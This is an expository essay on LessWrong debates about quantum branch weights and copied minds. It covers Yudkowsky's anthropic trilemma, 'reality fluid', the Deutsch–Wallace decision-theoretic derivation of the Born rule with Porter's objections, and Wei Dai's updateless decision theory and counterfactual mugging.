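Suppose you are a conscious program with a ticket in a quantum lottery and a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. You suspend yourself before the draw. If you win, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them all for ten seconds to experience the win, then suspends them and merges them back into one. (To merge two copies, the computer compares them bit by bit and keeps one if they match.) If you lose, you just wake up.

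If a trillion copies have a trillion times as much experience as one, the copying multiplies the weight of winning by a trillion. A trillion divided by a billion is 1,000, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that you will next see a screen announcing that you have won. After the merger you are a single program again, and you have no way of noticing that you used to run on a trillion processors. Yudkowsky considered five responses, which he called the "horns" of the trilemma:

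- Accept that the trick works. Anyone with enough computing power could then steer their own future experience into unlikely branches, although nobody else would see anything odd.
- Expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested. Someone who has won is almost certain to remain a winner, so the ordinary rules for combining probabilities would have to go.
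- Deny that anyone has a personal future. There will be a Yudkowsky in five seconds' time and there will be a Britney Spears, but it would be meaningless to say that the present Yudkowsky continues as one of them and not the other.
- Deny that extra copies add any weight.
- Observe that quantum branching avoids the problem, and look for similar rules that apply to copied programs.

Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept any of the first three. He doubted that a selfish person could calmly jump off a cliff because somebody else would hit the ground. The fourth has a problem with Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form by chance, complete with false memories, in a large enough universe. If the number of copies doesn't matter, one Boltzmann brain counts as much as all the ordinary copies of the same mind, and there is no obvious reason to expect the next moment to be orderly. The fourth response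 also may not stop the trick, because the trillion copies could each look at a slightly different scene, which would make them different people, and then forget the difference before merging.

The fifth rests on what Yudkowsky called a "truly remarkable observation". If the winner splits by quantum branching instead of copying, a trillion equal sub-branches share the winning branch's weight of one in a billion. If a quantum computer kept them coherent and merged them again, the resulting branch would still have a weight of one in a billion. LessWrong writers usually call branch weight "quantum measure", and in their terms, both splitting and merging conserve measure, so extra splitting never makes winning more likely. Wallace's branch counter, who would pay for an additional measurement in the winning branch, is also trying to make winning more likely by splitting, and weighting the branches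 removes the incentive in the same way.

This does not settle the original case, because copying a program is not quantum branching. All trillion copies run inside the one branch where you won. The Born rule gives that branch a weight of one in a billion, however many copies it contains, but does not determine how the number of copies affects what you should expect. There is also no conservation law for processors. Their owner can buy more, switch some off or transfer them from one mind to another, and Yudkowsky could not see what rule would play the role that conservation of measure plays in physics. Twelve years later, a commenter asked whether there had been any progress on the puzzle, and a participant who had been thinking about it since 1997 knew of no significant progress.

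### Reality fluid

Yudkowsky used "reality fluid" as a deliberately odd name for whatever makes some experiences weigh more than others. The term goes back at least to *Forcing Anthropics* (2009), where he wrote that he was "sorely confused" about what could make one computation real and another not, or how some universes and experiences could be "quantitatively realer than others" and possess more "reality-fluid". He kept the idea because, unless orderly experiences outweigh chaotic ones in some sense, he had no grounds for expecting the world to stay orderly for another second.

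Yudkowsky explained his discomfort most fully in *Mixed Reference* (2012), where he lengthened the name to "magical-reality-fluid". He proposed that every meaningful statement can eventually be analysed into physics and logic. For example, if one pile has two apples and another has three, the product of the two numbers is six. The six isn't a property of any particle on the table, but anyone can get it by applying arithmetic to the physical apples. On this view, a basic law that assigned degrees of reality to quantum worlds would be a third kind of thing. The law could just as easily raise amplitudes to the power 1.99999 instead of squaring them, without changing anything in the Schrödinger equation or in logic.

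For Yudkowsky, this meant that the analysis was unfinished. He compared the problem to that of explaining statements about what would have happened if Lee Harvey Oswald had not shot Kennedy. Such statements seem to describe universes that do not exist, but they can be understood as calculations on a causal model of the actual universe. Somebody had to invent causal models before this explanation was possible, and he hoped that similar work would eventually resolve the problem of reality fluid. In the comments he admitted that his current view still included the fluid and that it was "conceivable" that nobody would ever eliminate it.

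Some readers used the phrase with more confidence. One commenter explained reality fluid to a newcomer as squared amplitude, which measures how much something "actually happens". That covers the quantum case, but Yudkowsky also wanted the term to cover copied programs, which have no amplitude to square. Even in the quantum case, calling it reality fluid does not explain why squared amplitude should measure how much something happens.

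In November 2013 a reader asked whether Yudkowsky's views on the trilemma had changed. He replied that he was "slowly gravitating towards" the suspicion that a computer made of twice as much material has twice as much person inside it, though he was not yet convinced. He imagined slicing a flat computer into two thinner ones, each running the same program. If two computers contain twice as much experience as one, the extra experience ought to appear at some point during the slicing, but there is no exact point at which one process becomes two. He thought it simpler to suppose that the thick computer had the double amount all along. He also liked the resemblance to the Born rule, because slicing would then divide the experience without increasing it.

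Yudkowsky added that this did not resolve the trilemma, because a lottery winner could still add material to the computer and remove it later. Another commenter objected that a program contains no record of how thick its hardware is, so the supposed difference could not affect the person's thoughts. Yudkowsky answered "Damned if I know" when someone asked how the idea would apply to a mind running on a mechanical computer or scattered across many machines.

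### The decision-theoretic proof reaches LessWrong

Deutsch and Wallace had an answer to part of this confusion, and some LessWrong readers understood it reasonably well. In the 2009 discussion of the trilemma, a commenter described Wallace's programme and noticed that treating branching as uncertain might lead to different choices than caring about every successor, because only someone who cares about all of them could want variety among their lives. In another thread, a commenter quoted Wallace's defence of branching indifference and judged that his assumptions were not quite mandatory, but that carrying out any strategy without them would be practically impossible.

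The longest discussion began on 16 December 2011, when Mitchell Porter (2011) attacked the programme in *Problems of the Deutsch-Wallace version of Many Worlds*. He argued that branches can't be vague, because the reality people observe doesn't depend on anyone's definitions. He also argued that the derivation runs backwards. It starts from a ranking of actions, "divides out" the utilities and finds probabilities, so he concluded that somebody must have put the probabilities into the ranking beforehand. He cited Barnum and colleagues in support.

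The commenter pragmatist pointed out that those criticisms apply to Deutsch's proof but not to Wallace's later one. In the comments on *Problems of the Deutsch-Wallace version of Many Worlds*, pragmatist listed the assumptions of Wallace's proof and invited readers to choose one to reject.

Another commenter, Nisan, then asked whether the theorem showed only that someone who adopts the Born probabilities can find utilities that fit the agent's choices, while other probabilities would fit equally well with other utilities. In that case the proof would hardly justify the Born rule. According to pragmatist, the theorem does exclude the other probabilities, and Wallace's wording had encouraged the misreading. This is correct, because Wallace's axioms make an agent indifferent between bets that give the same reward on events of equal weight, whatever the reward is, and no choice of utilities can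 make unequal probabilities for those events fit that pattern.

Yudkowsky, who had been asked to join the discussion, wrote, "I don't buy the decision-theory thing." He did not think that changing his values could change the result of a quantum coin flip, and he concluded that this was not his version of many worlds. In reply, pragmatist wrote that Deutsch and Wallace didn't believe values could change the result either, and that their theorem yields the Born probabilities for any agent who obeys the axioms, whatever the agent's preferences over rewards. For example, if one person wants a prize and another would pay to avoid it, they will make opposite choices when offered a bet on an electron with weight 2/3 for "up", but both will treat "up" as twice as likely as "down".

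Pragmatist understood the theorem on this point, and Yudkowsky did not. Yudkowsky's remark would be a good objection to a theory in which probabilities vary with desires, but Wallace's proof shows that they do not. In another comment, apparently also his, he gave better reasons for doubt. He thought that nobody should be able to derive such a rule a priori, and that probability theory is more fundamental than decision theory. The proof is not purely a priori, since it depends on the quantum state and the Schrödinger equation. But someone who thinks that beliefs come before preferences can fairly object that it derives probabilities from preferences. The proof also does not answer Yudkowsky's question about the territory, unless he accepts that a probability is only a weight that guides rational action.

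### Porter's plasma

Porter had a different complaint, which did not depend on misreading the theorem. In the double-slit experiment, particles build up bright and dark bands on a screen, and he asked how the utility function of the person looking at the dark bands could explain them. The user pragmatist answered that the Schrödinger equation explains the bands, while the theorem explains why an observer should assign a probability close to zero to a flash in a dark one. However, where the amplitude is small but not zero, the equation implies that some branch contains the flash, so the equation cannot explain why people see darkness without a reason to disregard that branch.

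Porter went further, arguing that Wallace's proof presupposed the Born rule, which it was meant to establish. Physicists use the rule to explain why tables and atoms hold together, as well as to predict measurements. The quantum state also includes branches in which the observer's surroundings dissolve into plasma, and physicists ignore them because their amplitudes are tiny. Wallace's proof assumes a stable world from the start, because its agent must be able to prepare states, operate equipment and collect rewards. Porter argued that Wallace needed the Born rule to dismiss the plasma branches as negligible.

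Porter often put this in terms of numbers, claiming that most branches end in plasma and that if each branch exists once, all outcomes are equally probable. He also rejected degrees of reality. He imagined a casino owner assuring a customer that the roulette ball lands on every number equally but that double zero is "more real than the others". He thought one thing could exist more than another only if there were more copies of it.

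In response, pragmatist asked why counting should be the default. If a machine destroys Porter and creates two duplicates, and someone shoots one, half of his duplicates die, but pragmatist did not see how Porter could infer from this what to expect beforehand. The reply weakens the counting argument, which also needs a definite number of branches. It does not remove the circularity, because one still has to dismiss a plasma branch even if nobody can say how many branches there are.

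On that point, pragmatist conceded that the proof has presuppositions. It is meant to show why agents whose surroundings have been stable so far should follow the Born rule, and "is not supposed to prove everything". Similarly, pragmatist noted, cosmologists continue to use models that predict more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers, while assuming that they are not Boltzmann brains themselves. This is a fair defence of the theorem as a result about rational choice, but it is less useful to an Everettian who hopes to derive the whole observed world from the Schrödinger equation. Nor did pragmatist claim otherwise, and had already admitted to not being convinced that people who are about to branch should decide as if they were uncertain.

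## How did weighting many worlds enter LessWrong's theories of how agents should decide?

At first, Yudkowsky argued that believing in many worlds should hardly change anyone's decisions. In June 2008, he answered readers of his quantum physics essays who wondered whether fastening a seat belt in one world makes another self less likely to fasten theirs. He said it doesn't, because decisions have no special connection with branching. Decoherence splits a rock just as it splits a person. He advised people to almost always make the same decisions about an event that happens in nine worlds out of ten as about one with a 90% probability.

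He gave the same advice about unlikely worlds. Anyone tempted to dwell on a world with less than a trillionth of their future, he said, should first roll a ten-sided die until it shows twelve nines in a row. He called worlds outside one's own future a "generalized past", which may be horrible but which no one can change. He did allow that many worlds might affect ethics. Since other branches already contain plenty of people, he thought it made more sense to raise the average quality of life than to create as many people as possible.

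All this assumes that branch weights can serve as probabilities, and Yudkowsky could not explain why they can. Wei Dai, a programmer who had discussed such puzzles on mailing lists since 1997, was developing a decision theory in which the weights had a different role.

### Choosing for every instance at once

Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, imagined an oracle that answers questions to maximise social welfare. It simulates all possible worlds, finds every instance of itself that is considering the same question, and works out what would happen if they all gave the same answer. Dai suggested that people could decide this way too. Someone betting on a tossed coin knows that some worlds have heads and others tails, and that they contain versions of her who cannot tell which kind of world they are in. She can choose the bet with the best overall consequences if all of them make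 it, without asking how likely heads is.

Two years later, Dai explained why such an agent should not update its probabilities on what it sees. His example, in *Re: Parallel Universes* (2003), is a computer that prints the millionth binary digit of pi but gets it wrong in 1% of branches. You see a 0 and must guess the true digit. An ordinary reasoner starts at 50% and becomes 99% confident that the digit is 0. Dai's altruist, who cares about everyone in the multiverse, leaves the probability at 50% and counts the people affected. The versions of the altruist who see a 0 have 99% of the original weight if the digit is 0 and 1% if it is 1, so this method also favours 0 by 99 to 1.

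Doing both would count the evidence twice and give odds of 9,801 to 1. That makes no difference when right and wrong guesses matter equally. But if a wrong guess did 1,000 times as much harm as a right one did good, the double-counter would still guess, while the altruist would not. Dai called this "a very alien way of reasoning" and was not sure that any human could practise it in daily life.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, generalized the idea into what came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent is a program, S, which must choose an output for an input, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. It has a list of programs that may describe the universe, some of which run S within them, and it has preferences about how those programs run. For each possible output, the agent works out how the listed programs would run if S gave that output on input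 X, and chooses the output with the highest expected utility. Every copy of S with the same input gives the same output, so the agent is choosing for all of them.

If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each can represent those preferences. The agent never changes this distribution in response to observations, but uses them to identify which of its instances the present choice concerns. It can ignore any program that never runs S on that input and doesn't otherwise depend on the output, because no choice affects that program.

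Dai showed that this can reproduce ordinary learning. In his example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must predict the colour of each ball before it is drawn. The agent's score rewards accurate probabilities. Stating the proportion of red balls among those remaining gives the best average score over every possible order of drawing. The agent therefore says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, exactly as if it had updated.

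In 2010 Dai revised UDT so that the agent chooses a complete policy, covering every input it might receive, instead of one output at a time. This matters when copies have to coordinate. For example, two copies who see different numbers, and win only if they press different buttons, need one plan that covers both numbers. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. The agent picks the policy f that maximises

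EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) U(E),

where E is a possible way for all the programs to run, U(E) is its utility, and M(f,E) is the probability the agent gives to E if it adopts f. The agent can do this calculation before it receives any input at all.

### Paying for another branch

Vladimir Nesov posed the best-known test of this theory in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks for $100. On heads it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 on tails. Nesov used an ordinary coin. With a quantum coin whose two results have equal weight, both results happen, and a real successor on the heads branch either receives the $10,000 or misses out on it.

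Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. An updateless agent pays, because seeing tails has not changed the weights it started with. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the choice as one that affects the heads universe and the tails universe together.

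Tim May, a retired Intel physicist, had already objected to this kind of reasoning. In *Quantum Decision Theory*, May (2003) pointed out that branches have no causal influence on each other. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, so he thought it should ignore other branches completely. Yudkowsky's advice to live in one's own world also relies on this lack of causal influence.

Under UDT, handing over $100 on tails still causes nothing to happen on heads. But in the heads branch, Omega works out what the agent's program would do on tails, and a program gives the same output wherever it is computed. The connection between the branches comes from the predictor, not from quantum mechanics. Without a predictor or copy to create such a connection, an updateless agent has no reason to depart from Yudkowsky's advice.

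### Four readings of probability

UDT needs a set of weights to start with, and Dai had long doubted that objective weights exist. His example in *relevance of the real measure* (2001) has two universes, A with a weight of 0.9 and B with 0.1. A bet wins $10 in A and loses $10 in B. Most people would take it, but Dai noted that someone who cares only about B should refuse. He proposed that all possible universes exist without objective weights, and that each agent supplies its own as part of its utility function, as "an arbitrary and subjective choice".

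Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, answered that weights must determine what people are likely to experience, or the theory would predict nothing. "You can't just choose whatever reality you like", he wrote. Dai replied that people often care about things they will never experience, for example when they write wills or set up foundations.

He brought the question to LessWrong in December 2009. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, set out four ways to understand the probability of a possible world:

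- Only one world is real, and the probability is a belief about which one. But it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and since most possible worlds are lifeless, we would be very lucky to be alive.
- All possible worlds are real, and the probability is a belief about which one I am in. Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour any world, yet the weights cannot all be equal. (If there is one world for each whole number, for instance, no equal weights add up to 1.)
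- Some worlds are more real than others, and the probability measures how real each one is. This is the "reality fluid" view, and the amounts of fluid seem arbitrary.
- All possible worlds are real, and the probability is how much I care about each one. This is arbitrary too, but perhaps values are allowed to be.

Dai leaned towards the fourth reading because it leaves the most room for arbitrariness. Starting probabilities are supposed to represent total ignorance, but he could find no way to specify them without including some information. One popular method gives each world the chance that a computer running a random program would produce it, but somebody has to choose the computer, and different choices give different probabilities. The fourth reading also suited UDT, which already treats the weights as fixed and part of what the agent wants.

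A commenter objected that this would justify wishful thinking, because if no fact determines which worlds count, people could care only about those where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people don't have such preferences and cannot adopt them at will. He asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if he were given a conclusive argument that every possible world is real. If not, Dai argued, he must already care more about simple, orderly worlds. The commenter called this a good point.

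It is a good point about what people value, but it does not show that someone who really cared only about lucky worlds would be mistaken. Dai thought that moral philosophy offers some arguments about what to value, but that they are much weaker than the arguments about rationality. Another reader asked whether the fourth reading would make the observed frequencies of coin tosses meaningless. This is close to Kent's complaint about Everettian betting, and Dai's reading does not explain the frequencies either.

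### Caring without existence

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant went further in February 2014. He believed that every mathematical structure is part of one infinite multiverse, and that no part exists more than any other. In a dialogue he wrote to explain this, one speaker hopes that the creatures in a simulated world will survive, even after learning that nobody will ever run the simulation. The speaker cares less about them when he learns that their world has very complicated laws, because he finds it more beautiful when interesting worlds arise from simple rules. Because he weights his concern by simplicity, he makes the same decisions as someone who believes that simple worlds are more likely. He prepares for simple observations because his actions matter most to him in those cases, and he asks how this differs from expecting them.

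One reader found it unfair to care less about people because of their universe's physics. Dai suggested treating each universe as a program written as an endless string of 0s and 1s, and caring equally about every string. If ten digits specify a universe's laws, one string in 1,024 begins with those digits. A universe that needs twenty digits gets only about one string in a million, so simple universes receive far more concern in total. Garrabrant agreed with the calculation but denied that there is any fact about how many copies a universe has, apart from the weights he chose to assign. The number of digits also depends on the programming language, so Dai's equal treatment still contains an arbitrary choice. Dai said he was no surer of the caring view than he had been in 2009.

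### Copies and selfishness

The caring view also changes the puzzle about copied minds in Yudkowsky's trilemma. Dai thought that anticipating future experience was a habit evolution gave us, and that it would become harmful once minds could copy and merge. An updateless agent needs only the consequences of each policy and its preferences among them, so it doesn't need probabilities for what it will see next or which copy it is.

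Human preferences do not fit UDT neatly, because many of them concern what we expect to experience. Dai gave the example of someone who will be tortured in an hour and could spend that hour making copies of himself who will escape the torture, so that he can expect to be one of them. He cannot use UDT to choose until he decides how much he cares about each copy, and ordinary selfishness does not settle that. Dai considered choosing whichever preference would be most successful in evolution, but success depends on which worlds one looks at, so someone must decide which worlds matter before evolution can settle the weights. For example, in worlds where the winning lottery numbers always follow the digits of pi, the successful agents are those who bet on pi.

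Yudkowsky refused to switch to UDT because he could use it to decide what to do but not to predict what he would see. Dai replied that this was not a serious drawback in a theory for designing an AI, which can act well without anticipating anything. The objection still applies for a person who wants to know what will happen to them.

### How Dai's weights differ from those of Greaves

Greaves also treats weights as degrees of caring, but an agent who accepts the Deutsch–Wallace axioms must use the squared amplitudes as its weights. Dai's agent divides its concern among all possible worlds, including worlds with different laws of physics, and no axiom determines how much it cares about each one.

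Wallace's proof would be hard to extend to separate universes with different laws, because nobody could carry out its splitting and erasure steps between them. A commenter on Dai's 2009 post argued that people in a quantum universe must still follow the Born probabilities, but admitted that they had never seen anyone even try to explain how to weigh quantum worlds against worlds where quantum mechanics is false.

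UDT does not require the Born rule even inside a quantum universe, since it allows preferences about several branches taken together. One example from Dai's mailing-list discussions is an agent who slightly prefers apples to oranges but also likes variety, and who therefore chooses an apple on heads and an orange on tails. In Wallace's theory, this choice is inconsistent if the successor on tails would rather have the apple. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), Price similarly argues that the Everett interpretation gives agents something new to have preferences about, and that these preferences need not follow the Born weights.

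An agent who pays on tails in counterfactual mugging seems to violate Wallace's axiom of state supervenience, though this is an inference from the axioms and not a published result. Suppose Alice sees tails, Omega asks her for $100, and she destroys every record of the offer after she decides. In a second case, she also sees tails, but a stranger asks for the $100 and no predictor is waiting in the heads branch. She again destroys the records. If she pays, her branch ends up in the same physical state in both cases, and the same is true if she refuses. Yet an updateless Alice pays Omega and refuses the stranger.

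In Wallace's proof, an agent's successors rank their options by the states those options produce in their own branch. If state supervenience applies only to those branch states, Alice violates it, because her preference on tails depends on what happens on heads. She satisfies it if it applies to the whole quantum state, since the other branch contains an Alice with $10,000 only in the first case. But Wallace's proof needs the axiom to apply to individual branches, because it builds the original agent's preferences from those of successors who consider only their own branches.

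If Alice updates, she keeps the axiom but disagrees with herself over time. Before the toss she wants to be someone who pays, but after tails she refuses. She would therefore have a motive to hire a minder, as would an agent who follows Albert's fatness rule. Ordinary quantum bets don't force a choice between the axiom and consistency over time, because what one successor does doesn't affect another's reward. In those bets, an updateless agent who uses the Born weights and values each branch separately will bet as Wallace recommends.

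### Did Deutsch or Wallace influence UDT?

Dai knew about Deutsch's proof by April 2002, when he told the mailing list in *decision theory papers* that he had "recently found" Deutsch's 1999 paper and asked whether anyone wanted to discuss it (Dai 2002). He had already proposed choosing for all one's instances and treating weights as degrees of caring. He made the second proposal two years before Greaves's paper, so he cannot have taken it from her.

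Dai could have heard of Deutsch's argument earlier. In July 2001, Hanson sent a note on the proof, *Deutsch's quantum probability derivation*, to the Extropians mailing list, which Dai had joined in 1997. People in these circles also followed both subjects. Jacques Mallah, who had argued with Dai in 2001 that any reasonable goal must take account of the amount of conscious experience, later attacked Deutsch and Wallace in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008).

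Neither of Dai's 2009 posts cites Deutsch, Wallace or Greaves. The founding post presents UDT as a synthesis of ideas from LessWrong with some of his own, and *Timeline of decision theory* lists an email that he later called "a 2006 proto-UDT". Many worlds did help motivate UDT. Dai (2012), in *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, includes the question of how to decide if all possible worlds exist, "or just in the MWI" (the many-worlds interpretation), and quantum suicide, which means gambling with one's life on the view that one will only experience the branches where one survives. In the comments, he recalled once thinking that a decision could not change the quantum state and only selected the branch in which one's consciousness would continue. Dai and the Everettians were therefore working on a common problem, but there is no proof that UDT descends from Deutsch's or Wallace's work.

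LessWrong writers have continued to use and dispute the caring view. One supporter extended it to impossible worlds, arguing that a person might pay a penny to protect their family in case a distant digit of pi is even, and another in case it is odd, although one of those cases is logically impossible. A critic argued that caring less about people in low-weight branches conflicts with the common utilitarian belief that distance does not reduce anyone's moral worth. Commenters were still linking to Dai's four readings in March 2024, in a debate about whether agents should update on their own existence. They were still linking to his founding UDT post in March 2026, in a discussion of one of the standard axioms of expected utility.
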